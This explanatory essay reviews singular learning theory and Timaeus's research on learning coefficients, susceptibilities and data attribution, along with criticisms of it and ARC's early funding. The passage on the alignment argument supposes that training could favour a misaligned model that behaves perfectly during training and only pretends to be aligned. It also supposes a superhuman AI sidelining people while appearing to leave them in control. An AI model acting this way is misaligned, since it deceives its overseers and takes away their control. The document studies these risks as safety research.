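Timaeus started from an existing theory, whereas ARC had to build most of its own from scratch. Sumio Watanabe, then at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proved the main theorems of singular learning theory (SLT) between 1999 and 2010. Timaeus and its collaborators, many of them at the University of Melbourne, adapted his central quantity to individual trained networks, worked out how to estimate it and extended some of the theorems. They also argued that the theory matters for alignment.

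### Why neural networks are singular

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions with parameters that select one of them. Bell curves have two parameters, a centre and a width, and anyone who knows the exact curve can work out both. Statisticians call a model regular if its parameters can always be recovered from the distribution and every small change to them clearly affects the predictions, and singular otherwise.

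A tiny network that computes a × tanh(bx) outputs zero for every x whenever a or b is zero. On a graph of a against b, these settings form two lines that cross. The crossing point is a singularity, and the loss around it is not shaped like a bowl. Larger networks have many such ways to change the weights without changing the output. For example, a neuron with no outgoing connections can have any incoming weights, and two neurons with identical incoming weights can divide their outgoing weight between them in any proportion.

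Watanabe wrote in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) that models with layers or hidden variables are generally singular. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), three years before Timaeus existed, Murfet, Susan Wei and others argued for applying Watanabe's theory to deep learning.

### The free energy formula

SLT describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all possible settings of the weights instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior φ(w) and shifts probability towards settings that fit the data. After n examples, the share of a region U is proportional to

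Z_n(U) = ∫_U e^(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where L_n(w) is the average loss on those examples. The free energy F_n is −log Z_n, so a region with lower free energy has more of the probability. Watanabe proved that

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder,

where w₀ is the best setting of the weights and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The learning coefficient, λ, acts as a penalty for complexity. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, which gives a formula that statisticians had used since 1978. In a singular model λ is smaller than d/2, provided the prior doesn't rule out the singularities.

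λ measures how quickly the volume of weights with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε approaches zero. When m is 1, this volume is proportional to ε^λ for small ε. If the loss is w², the weight must lie within √ε of zero, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it must lie within the fourth root of ε, so λ is 1/4. Making ε 16 times smaller shrinks the allowed range by a factor of four for w² but only two for w⁴. In general, halving ε requires specifying the weights with λ more bits of precision.

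Suppose a learner with a flat prior has seen a million examples and is comparing two equally accurate solutions, one with a loss of w² around it and the other with w⁴. The integral of e^(−nw²) is about 0.0018 and the integral of e^(−nw⁴) is about 0.057, so the learner favours the w⁴ solution by a factor of about 32, which is roughly n^(1/4). After 100 million examples the factor would be about 100. But a small difference in accuracy can cancel this advantage. At a million examples, it would disappear if the w⁴ solution's loss were just 3.5 millionths higher.

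This competition can make a Bayesian learner change its mind abruptly. A simple solution and a more accurate, more complex one have equal free energy, ignoring the smaller terms, when

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in loss).

If the two solutions differ by 10 in λ and by 0.001 in loss, the learner favours them equally at about 117,000 examples. At 110,000 examples it favours the simple solution by more than 400 to 1, and at 125,000 it favours the accurate one by about 2,000 to 1. Watanabe calls such a jump a phase transition.

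In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, Watanabe (2024) considers these jumps a problem for alignment because they make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong. He also says that inspecting a singular model's weights doesn't show whether it learned what its designer intended, because no weight has a unique role.

Singularities can also reduce a model's error on new data. A Bayesian learner's average error on new data exceeds the best its model could achieve by about λ/n. With a million parameters and a million examples, this excess is 0.5 for a regular model and would be 0.005 for a singular network with a λ of 5,000.

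Calculating λ exactly requires a change of coordinates that turns the loss into a simple product of powers. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that such a change always exists. But *Dead Directions* (2026) points out that computing it is impractical for a typical neural network, so researchers have to estimate λ.

### The local learning coefficient

Watanabe's λ describes a whole model and the best settings available in it. Someone studying a trained network wants to know about the particular solution that training found. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore consider only a small ball around that solution, w\*, in which no other setting has a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings in the ball whose loss is within ε of the loss at w\*. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the number λ(w\*) for which, as ε approaches zero,

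V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ(w\*) (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant.

This is a fairly small step from Watanabe's work, since his 2009 book had already compared the free energies of different regions. The LLC paper first appeared in August 2023, two months before Timaeus announced itself. A later version lists two of its five authors at Timaeus, two at the University of Melbourne and one at Monash University. The collaboration that Timaeus grew out of therefore deserves as much credit as Timaeus.

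The LLC has an advantage over older measures of how flat the loss is around a solution because it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Measures based on curvature can change even when the network's function doesn't. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out changes the curvature of the loss but not what the network does.

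The LLC is also related to compression. One way to transmit data is to send a description of a model, then the data encoded using that model. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that, when there is a lot of data, some code of this kind is longer than an ideal code by an amount that depends on the LLC. Timaeus had planned work on this question with the UK AI Security Institute, partly because the limits of compression affect how easily someone could steal a model's weights from a company.

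### Estimating the LLC and what can go wrong

Lau and colleagues adapted a method from Watanabe's 2012 paper. Their estimator is

λ̂(w\*) = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w\*)), with β = 1/log n.

The average E is over random settings of the weights near w\*, drawn with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²).

The first term in the exponent makes settings with a low loss more likely, and the second keeps them near w\* with a strength γ that the researcher chooses. The estimator measures how much the loss rises when the weights move at random, and a small rise means a simple solution. Without the second term, it gives exactly 1/2 for a loss of w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

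The researchers draw these random settings by running gradient descent from w\*, adding a slight pull back towards w\* and a random nudge at each step. They discard the early steps, average the loss over the rest and subtract the loss at w\*. Each step takes roughly as much computation as a training step.

A poor choice of γ can ruin the estimate. With a million examples and γ set to 10,000, the estimate for w² is 0.47, close to the correct 0.5. For w⁴ it is about 0.002 instead of 0.25, because the pull keeps the weight from reaching the places where the loss starts to rise. The error is therefore worst for the solutions that SLT was designed to describe. If the pull is too weak, the weights may move to a different solution. If that solution has a lower loss, the estimate can be negative. Lau and colleagues conjecture that their estimator approaches the true LLC under suitable conditions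 on γ, but they haven't proved this or identified the conditions.

Researchers can check the method only where they know the right answer. The most realistic such case is a deep linear network, which multiplies its inputs by several grids of weights with no nonlinear function in between. The estimates matched the theory in deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several sampling methods on linear networks and found that the ones that adapt their step sizes do best. But even for linear networks, computing the exact answer for a typical setting of the weights becomes infeasible as the network grows.

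For other networks, Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between similar models rather than relying on the absolute values. They also say it is unclear whether real data satisfy an assumption of the theory that limits how much the loss on individual examples can vary near the best solution. Timaeus reports that a few hundred samples often give consistent estimates for models with billions of weights. This is encouraging about the amount of compute needed, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

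### The alignment argument

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) sets out why this mathematics should matter for safety. Its first premise is that generalisation depends on a network's internal structure, which its score doesn't reveal. The tumour detector's score, for example, doesn't show whether it has only learned to recognise one hospital's scanner.

Their next premise is that most alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, work by shaping the training data. Developers affect the model's internal algorithms indirectly, by changing the data. This changes the loss landscape, which influences the algorithm that training settles on.

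SLT gives a reason to worry about which algorithm that will be. Let u be a simple, misaligned solution and v a complex, aligned one. The logarithm of the odds in favour of u is approximately

n(L_n(v) − L_n(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) log n.

If v is more accurate, the first term is negative, but the second is positive because v is more complex. A Bayesian learner gives the misaligned solution more probability until n is large enough for the first term to outweigh the second. This can happen even if the developers specified what they want perfectly, so that the aligned solution fits the data best.

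The amount of data needed could be very large. Suppose the two solutions differ on only one example in a million, the misaligned one has an extra loss of 1 on each such example, and the aligned one's λ is higher by 1,000. It would take about 24 billion examples for the formula to favour the aligned solution. If a misaligned model behaves perfectly throughout training, the first term is zero, so the formula favours whichever solution is simpler, and more data of the same kind strengthens that effect.

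The argument also works only if the misaligned solution is the simpler one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think this is likely because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that usually agrees with them could be much simpler. They add that real data contain patterns that developers may not want a model to act on, such as the fact that acquiring power is useful for almost any goal. A superhuman AI might also learn that people make worse decisions than it does, and sideline them while making it look as if they were still in control.

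They conclude that aligning models by shaping data requires understanding how data shape a model's structure and how that structure determines its behaviour. They want researchers to learn first to "read" a trained model's structure and then to "write" it by designing the data.

The weakest premise is that aligned behaviour has the higher λ. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues support it with intuitions about complexity rather than estimates of λ for aligned and misaligned solutions. A disposition to do what the user asks might be simpler than a disposition to pretend to do it.

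They also respond to two objections. The first is that trial and error has worked well so far and may continue to be enough. They reply that engineers built steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at extreme pressures and temperatures. This is a fair argument for having a theory, though it doesn't show that SLT is the right one. The second objection is that nobody will ever understand neural networks well enough to make them safe. They concede that this may be right, but point out that physicists once thought the insides of stars were beyond understanding too.

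### Skalse's criticism

Less than a month after Timaeus announced itself, Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that SLT doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points will probably do badly on new points, while a neural network with 500,000 weights, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, does well on new images. An explanation has to identify a difference between them, but SLT's theorems apply to both.

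Skalse's main objection is that a low λ need not mean a simple function. To illustrate this, Skalse describes a machine that learns curves of the form

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + …,

up to x⁴, whose coefficient is a product of five parameters. Skalse argued that this machine would prefer x⁴ to simpler curves that fit the data equally well, because there are more ways to vary the parameters around x⁴ without changing the function.

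This example doesn't work. Under Watanabe's rules, if the data cover a range of x, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ, regardless of how many parameters are multiplied together or whether the coefficient is zero. Every curve in the family therefore has a λ of 5/2. Only the multiplicity m differs, and it slightly favours x² over x⁴. Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which curve had the lower λ, but he accepted that some model with the property Skalse wanted must exist.

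Lau and colleagues later constructed one. It has a single weight w between 0 and 1 and computes

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple rule and f₂ is a table of random answers. Around w = 1, where the model follows the rule, λ is 1/2. Around w = 0, where it uses the random table, the loss rises only as w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. A Bayesian learner would favour the random table if both fitted the data. Lau and colleagues therefore agree with Skalse that a bias towards low λ can't by itself explain why neural networks prefer simple functions. They consider their example contrived, since the weights of a real network are more like a program's source code than a dial between two ready-made answers.

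In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all. He agreed that it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. The theory relates the error to λ and a few other quantities, but it doesn't explain why these are low for real networks. Murfet also accepted that introductory posts about SLT had led some readers to expect too much. He saw its value in understanding phase transitions and the structures that emerge in training, and Skalse agreed that it could help there.

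Other commenters gave reasons to expect low λ to correlate with ordinary simplicity in neural networks. For example, if a network with three neurons generated the data, a network with four has an extra neuron and so more ways to fit the data, which lowers λ. Skalse replied that this assumes the world resembles a small neural network. Skalse still thought that low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks, and objected only to the claim that SLT explains why.

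Skalse prefers a different explanation, in which far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones, so training is likely to find a simple one. Patrick Forré, a machine learning professor at the University of Amsterdam, thought the two sides were closer than they seemed. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, he wrote that Skalse's explanation could itself count as part of SLT because it is also a theory of how singular models learn.

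This exchange weakens the alignment argument more than Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge. If simplicity in the ordinary sense and a low λ don't always occur together, the observation that human values are complicated doesn't establish that aligned behaviour has a high λ.

### How much data is enough

Skalse also objected that Watanabe's theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already guarantees good generalisation. Murfet replied that only experiments can show whether the formulas are accurate for realistic amounts of data. The formulas had worked surprisingly well for a toy model, but he considered the question open for language models.

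Vaintrob, who also criticised ARC's agenda, develops this objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He points out that the theory's predictions require exact singularities, and that with finite data the errors can be enormous in a model with many parameters. In a one-parameter model with loss w⁴ + 0.001w², for example, the true λ is 1/2 because the w² term dominates very close to zero. But with fewer than about a million examples, a Bayesian learner is influenced mostly by the w⁴ term and behaves as though λ were 1/4, so 1/4 is the more useful value in practice.

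This may be less of a problem for Timaeus's measurements than for the theorems, because the estimator also works at a finite scale and would tend to detect the w⁴ term. But the estimated LLC then depends on the scale of measurement. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) makes a related point about the LLC's definition, which requires choosing a neighbourhood size.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

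SLT's theorems are about Bayesian learning, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through the possible weights. Skalse didn't think this mattered much, because experiments suggest that the two find similar functions. Murfet thought the gap was bigger. Another commenter noted that networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) sometimes memorise the answers even though a general solution exists, and argued that this can't be explained without distinguishing gradient descent from Bayesian learning. Someone else replied that a Bayesian learner would also memorise occasionally, so the question is whether it would do so as often as gradient descent does.

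Timaeus's researchers hypothesise that the solutions gradient descent favours after a given number of steps are similar to those a Bayesian learner favours after some number of examples, and that the two numbers rise together. Chen, Murfet and others proposed a stronger version in 2023, in which every sudden change during training has a corresponding Bayesian phase transition. Experiments on small networks have given some support to this idea, but nobody has proved it.

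The gap also remains in the newest theoretical work. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly use to train AI agents. Watanabe's version assumes a fixed source of data, but an agent's data depend on what it does. Elliott and colleagues replace the loss with regret, how far an agent's average reward falls short of the best possible. They also reweight experience collected under earlier policies, so that a recorded episode counts double if the policy under consideration is twice as likely as the old one to take the actions in it.

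They prove that the free energy around a suitable policy w₀ is

F_n = nG_n(w₀) + λ log n + smaller terms,

where G_n is the estimated regret. A Bayesian learner should therefore start with simple policies that earn little reward and switch to more complex ones as it gains experience. Elliott and colleagues found this pattern when they trained an agent by gradient descent in a small maze.

The theorem requires that no episode can turn out better than the best policy's average from the same starting point. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the model can represent an optimal policy. It fails if luck plays a part, because a lucky episode can beat the best policy's average. For policies that are only locally optimal, Elliott and colleagues need a further condition that has to be checked case by case. This is a significant limitation because the early stages they predict consist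 of such policies. They describe the relationship between their theorem and gradient descent as an open challenge, and use the theorem to suggest what experiments should look for.

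## Timaeus's experiments on neural networks

SLT's theorems describe an idealised learner, so Timaeus needed experiments to find out how much they explain about real networks. In early 2024, four months after its launch, Timaeus wrote that nobody had been sure at the start whether researchers could estimate SLT's main quantities in large enough networks, or whether the theory's predictions would hold for realistic models, especially language models. Timaeus thought its first few months of work had reduced these doubts considerably, and it hoped to analyse GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by the end of the year.

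### Stages of learning in small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. Transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to help predict the next one. One model had about 3 million parameters and predicted ordinary text, while the other had about 50,000 and solved linear regression problems from examples in its input.

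Hoogland and colleagues plotted the estimated LLC against training time and marked a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off, which gave five stages for each model. They then looked for changes in the model that matched the stages. In its first 900 steps, the language model learned which token usually follows which. By step 6,500 it had learned common phrases of three or four tokens. Between then and step 17,000 it formed an induction circuit, a structure that other researchers had described in 2022.

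An induction circuit lets a model repeat sequences from earlier in a text. Suppose "Harry Potter" has appeared once and "Harry" has just come up again. A head in the first layer has marked "Potter" as the token that came after "Harry", so a head in the second layer can find "Potter" and predict it as the next token.

The regression model first learned to ignore its examples and guess zero. It then learned to use them, and later got worse at handling inputs of unusual size. Eight of the ten stages coincided with changes that Hoogland and colleagues could identify. They found no such changes in either model's last stage, which for the language model took up about two thirds of training. Similar stages appeared when they retrained the models from different random weights. The LLC added information about the regression model's stages, because standard measures of curvature didn't show clear boundaries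 between them.

SLT had suggested that there would be stages, and that the LLC would typically rise as the loss fell. It hadn't predicted what the models would learn in each stage, which the researchers worked out afterwards. In some stages the LLC fell, including the one in which the language model began to complete its induction circuit. This doesn't contradict SLT, because a lower LLC also reduces the free energy if the loss stays the same, but Hoogland and colleagues say that no existing theory fully accounts for it. Timaeus had originally hoped for abrupt transitions, but the stages weren't necessarily fast, and it began to use the term "developmental stages" instead.

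In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) then estimated a separate LLC for each of the language model's 16 attention heads by varying only that head's weights. They could also measure the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code, to see how much of a head's complexity related to that text.

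During training, the 16 curves separated into groups. A standard clustering algorithm, using only the curves, sorted the heads into the same groups that the researchers had found by examining what each head does. In the second layer, LLCs were low for heads that performed simple tasks, such as repeating sequences or matching brackets, and high for heads that had memorised many phrases.

Wang and colleagues also predicted that measuring the loss on code, which is repetitive but contains few of the phrases common in ordinary writing, would raise the LLCs of the induction heads and lower those of the phrase-memorising heads. Both predictions were right. One of the two induction heads had a much higher LLC on code than the other, which suggested that it specialised in patterns common there. When they disabled that head, the worst-affected predictions tended to involve punctuation and special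 characters. This confirmation by an independent method is good evidence that the LLC measurements are informative. But nobody knows the true LLCs of these heads, and Wang and colleagues trust only the order of their estimates.

In another experiment, Timaeus and its collaborators studied regression models that first learn a general method and then replace it with one that memorises the training problems. This happened only when the number of different training problems was intermediate. Their explanation was that the memorising method is more accurate on the training data but more complex, and that its complexity grows with the number of problems. SLT accounts for this pattern well, but the researchers already knew about the switch when they applied the theory.

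### Susceptibilities

A head's LLC is a single number, which doesn't reveal how the head treats any particular token. To find this out, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced susceptibilities. For a component C, such as an attention head, and a token y that follows a context x, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L).

Here ℓ_xy is the loss on that one token, L is the average loss, and φ_C is the rise in average loss when only C's weights change. The covariance is over small random changes to the weights, which the researchers generate much as they do when estimating the LLC. Suppose that whenever a change to one head raises the average loss, it raises the loss on "Potter" after "Harry" even more. The susceptibility is then negative, which suggests that the head helps predict "Potter". If the loss on "Potter" falls when the average loss rises, the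 susceptibility is positive and the head probably works against that prediction.

The same number measures how strongly the component would respond if the training data contained slightly more of that token in that context, so it relates directly to Timaeus's interest in how data shape a model.

Baker and colleagues returned to the 3-million-parameter language model and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in how its heads respond. The strongest pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it exactly separated the five heads in the induction circuit from the other eleven. If each head had been assigned to a side by coin toss, the chance of an exact match in both layers would have been about 1 in 16,000. The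 induction circuit also appeared this way in all four separately trained models they examined.

The result is impressive because the calculation used no information about the circuit. However, the researchers recognised the circuit because they had mapped it in 2024, and SLT had not predicted that it would appear in the second component. The third component was harder to interpret because it grouped two heads whose role was less clear with three that earlier work had linked to bracket matching.

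Susceptibilities also correlated very little with the effect of disabling a head, the usual way to test what the head does. Baker and colleagues treat this as a sign that the measurements contain new information. It could also mean that susceptibilities capture something that has less effect on the model's behaviour.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) follows this model's susceptibilities as it trains. It uses UMAP, a program for drawing high-dimensional data, to map tokens so that those with similar susceptibilities lie close together. Similar kinds of token tended to occupy the same parts of the map in four training runs. The map became thicker in one direction as the induction circuit formed, and spacing characters formed a separate "fin". The researchers described what they saw but did not test predictions, and UMAP can distort the distances between points.

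Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, therefore used UMAP only for illustration and looked for clusters in the original measurements. They measured susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a research model with 14 million parameters, for 780,000 tokens drawn equally from 13 kinds of text. They linked each token to those with the most similar susceptibilities, then searched for groups with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links that lead outside it. A randomly chosen group has a conductance of about 1.

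This gave 510 clusters. Asterisks that mean multiplication fell into different clusters from those that mark italics. The letters h, u and y shared a cluster when they were variables after a multiplication sign. A language model described the clusters, and the researchers reviewed its descriptions. They also examined 30 clusters chosen at random, and in most, more than 90% of the tokens fitted a single theme.

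Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by breaking the statistics of text into patterns. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, they are part of similar patterns, so the model should respond to them similarly. The theory therefore predicts that clusters of this kind will exist, but it can't predict which ones, because that would require the exact probability of every continuation of every text.

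The researchers compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, a popular method for breaking a network's internal activity into simpler features. They found a matching feature for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%). The features came from the larger Pythia-70M because suitable ones for Pythia-14M weren't available. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods work quite differently. The unmatched clusters could be discoveries, noise or a result of comparing two different models. Other researchers had also found about 1,000 clusters in a different language model by grouping its internal activity directly, so readable clusters are only weak evidence for SLT in particular.

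### Which training examples matter

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, used similar sampling to estimate how one training example affects a model's performance on another. Their measure is

influence of i on j = −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j),

where ℓ_i and ℓ_j are the losses on the two examples. If random changes to the weights tend to raise or lower both losses together, the influence is negative, meaning that more training on i should reduce the loss on j. The classical method requires inverting a huge table of curvatures, which is mathematically impossible for a singular model without some adjustment. Practical methods such as EK-FAC, one of the best available, rely on approximations.

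This work includes Timaeus's most direct comparison with a leading method, EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues retrained an image classifier with about 2 million parameters on many random subsets of its data, then checked how well each method had predicted the resulting losses. Their method did about as well as EK-FAC. It was slightly worse with larger datasets, though within the margin of error, and slightly better with smaller ones. On Pythia-14M it did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to sampling being harder in language models.

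The result doesn't test SLT very directly, because the covariance formula comes from Bayesian statistics and would still hold if SLT were useless for understanding neural networks. SLT makes a more distinctive prediction about how influence changes over time. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) set out to test that prediction in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. The two lead researchers on the project worked outside Timaeus.

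Suppose a Bayesian learner is switching between two solutions and gives one of them probability p. The switch adds a term to the covariance between the losses on examples i and j:

p(1 − p)Δ_iΔ_j,

where Δ_i and Δ_j are the differences in expected loss between the two solutions. If both differences are 2, this term is 0.36 when p is 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. Lee and colleagues therefore predicted that influence could peak during a transition, most strongly for the examples on which the two solutions disagree. They also predicted that the same example could help at one stage and do harm at another.

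They tested this in a two-layer linear network that learned the properties of various animals and plants. Early in training, the example of a dog helped the network learn about a sparrow, because the network was still learning to distinguish animals from plants. Later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, the dog made it harder to learn about the sparrow. Retraining the network without the dog showed a similar pattern. Leaving an example out for only a short period affected the loss most when that period coincided with the predicted peak in the example's influence.

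This is one of the better tests of Timaeus's approach, because the predictions came first and retraining could have refuted them. But the network was very simple, and earlier work had already shown mathematically that it learns broad categories before narrow ones. Lee and colleagues also report sudden changes in influence in language models, for tokens such as delimiters and repeated sequences, that line up with already known developmental stages.

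### Changing what a network learns

The experiments so far in this account mostly concern reading a network's structure. In January 2026, Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to control it by changing the training data. Let dh be a small change in how much weight training gives to each kind of example, and dμ the resulting change in some measured properties of the network. Susceptibilities connect the two:

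dμ = χ dh.

Someone who wants a particular change in the network can solve this equation in reverse:

dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. When an exact solution exists, this gives the smallest change to the data that should produce the desired result. The equation assumes that the changes are tiny, whereas any useful intervention has to be large enough to matter.

Wang and Murfet first applied this to the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They identified the tokens that most strongly engage the circuit and gave them 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their normal weight in training. They trained four models for each weighting. With zero weight, almost no induction heads formed. With higher weights, the circuit formed earlier, and models trained with four times the normal weight often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

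The result confirmed their prediction, but a much simpler argument leads to the same prediction. If training ignores mistakes on repeated sequences, it does little to teach a model to repeat them. The experiment shows that susceptibilities can pick out relevant tokens, but it doesn't show that they do this better than a search for repeated sequences would.

In their other, more demanding experiment, they trained small transformers to judge whether brackets were correctly nested, as in "(())". The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could therefore classify every training sequence correctly either by checking the nesting or by checking that the two numbers matched. Testing it on the missing sequences showed which rule it had learned.

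Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so SLT predicts that a Bayesian learner will favour the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise one rule's LLC more than the other's. They found that adding more "almost nested" sequences, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, should make the nesting rule more complex. Both rules reject these sequences, so the new examples weren't direct evidence for either rule.

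The researchers trained 100 networks on each dataset. With the original data, average accuracy on the missing sequences was 31%, because most networks counted brackets but some checked the nesting. After the researchers added the "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned to count, and accuracy fell to 0.4%. In earlier measurements on 15 existing networks, the LLC had risen substantially for the nesting rule but hardly at all for counting, as predicted.

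Pushing networks towards the nesting rule was harder. Wang and Murfet added sequences with almost equal numbers of brackets, which they expected to raise the LLC of the counting rule. Average accuracy did rise, to 49.7%, but not for the reason they intended. The LLC fell for both rules, and most for nesting. They suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for their linear equation.

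This experiment is the closest Timaeus has come to demonstrating its plan for alignment, because it changed which of two equally successful rules a network learned. But the main comparison was with the original data, so it doesn't show that using susceptibilities to choose examples works better than having a knowledgeable person choose them. The method also started from networks that had already learned each rule, which Wang and Murfet could tell apart by testing them on the missing sequences. Developers worried about a model that only pretends to be aligned may have no such test, and no confirmed examples of either aligned or pretending models.

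### An agent that looks for cheese

Elliott and colleagues tested their extension of SLT to reinforcement learning on a simulated mouse in a grid of 121 squares. They used a network with 15 convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition. The mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the reward was larger if it got there sooner. In 40% of training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere.

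They predicted that regret would fall suddenly between plateaus during training, and that the LLC would rise at each fall. Others had already seen agents learn in stages, so the prediction about the LLC was more distinctive. The grid was small enough to calculate the agent's regret exactly, so the LLC was the main uncertain measurement.

The mouse first learned to move up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, collecting the cheese if it was on a suitable route. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. Across 25 training runs, the estimated LLC averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The standard deviations were about 6, 47 and 85, so the averages are well separated.

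The predictions were correct, but SLT gave only the direction of the changes, not their size. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for these 25 runs to make the three-stage pattern as common as possible. With some other settings, the mouse skipped the middle stage. The LLC declined slowly during the last stage while the mouse's behaviour stayed much the same. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network finding a simpler way to represent the same policy.

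The middle stage is relevant to alignment. If developers stopped training there and tested the mouse only with cheese in the corner, it would appear to have learned the right goal, but its actual policy was simpler than the intended one and had a much lower LLC. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues need this kind of evidence for their alignment argument, though one mouse in one grid supports it only slightly.

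### Do the methods work on models with billions of parameters?

In early 2025, Timaeus wrote that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". The technique it discussed was LLC estimation, which it said often gave consistent estimates. It didn't name the models or give an accuracy figure.

Later papers name their models, so readers can compare the largest model researchers ran each method on with the largest on which they checked the results in some independent way.

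| Quantity | Largest model measured | Largest independent check |
|---|---|---|
| LLC | "Billions of parameters", model not named | Linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, compared with exact values |
| Influence of training examples | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-14M, compared with retraining; less accurate than EK-FAC |
| Susceptibilities | A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model | Pythia-14M, where half the clusters matched features from another method |

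Kreer and colleagues ran their influence method on Pythia-2.8B and found sensible connections, such as between "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three". These examples don't measure the method's accuracy. They also compared their method with EK-FAC across the Pythia family, but only on time and memory, because retraining such large models many times would have taken too much compute. Their method was about 100 times faster on the largest models. This is an advantage if its results are accurate enough, which the test on Pythia-14M leaves in doubt.

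Gordon and colleagues checked whether the tokens in their 510 clusters stayed together when they measured susceptibilities in larger models. The clusters' conductance remained well below 1 in every model they tried, up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the patterns aren't unique to Pythia-14M. But when they searched for new clusters in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. A larger model should recognise more patterns in text, so the lower count suggests that the method becomes less sensitive as models grow. Gordon and colleagues suggest possible causes, including the difficulty of sampling in more dimensions and the larger number of patterns to which these models respond.

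Timaeus's first uncertainty from 2024 is therefore only partly resolved. Researchers can calculate these quantities for models with billions of parameters, but these experiments don't establish how accurate the results are. Timaeus had planned to reach tens, and possibly hundreds, of billions of parameters in 2025. In January 2026, Gordon and colleagues wrote that nobody had demonstrated susceptibility analysis at the scale of frontier models, the largest of which have hundreds of times more parameters than Pythia-2.8B.

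### No change yet to a model in use

None of these experiments changed a safety-relevant behaviour of a model that people use. The interventions affected an induction circuit in a tiny language model and the rules that small networks used to classify brackets. The cheese experiment concerned a safety problem, but it measured how the problem develops and was not an attempt to correct it.

In early 2025, Timaeus had hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within 6–12 months. One project with the UK AI Security Institute was meant to use SLT to tell whether a model did well on an evaluation because it had memorised the answers. Timaeus also wanted to predict how easily someone could undo a model's safety training. Both tools would be useful even if the larger theory of alignment failed, but the experiments described here don't include a successful test of either.

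Timaeus may have been moving towards more realistic interventions by mid-2026. By then it had uploaded 1,943 models to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Judging by their names, the latest came from reinforcement learning on language models with up to a billion parameters, and at least one run involved the sentiment of the model's text. Users could notice a change in sentiment, but the listing includes no results.

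## Staff, money and computing power

A few people at each organisation produced most of the work described so far, and little of it needed much computing power. This makes the lack of practical results easier to excuse. But both lines of research are becoming more expensive, so the early budgets are a poor guide to future costs.

### ARC's money before and after it split

In early 2022 ARC had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu. *ARC is hiring!* advertised for one or two more researchers, at $150,000 to $400,000 a year.

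Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was an early funder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It lists a recommended grant of $265,000 for general support, dated March 2022, and a further $1.25 million over two years, recommended that November. Good Ventures, a partner foundation, lists the same amount and date for the second grant. Open Philanthropy lists no other grants to ARC.

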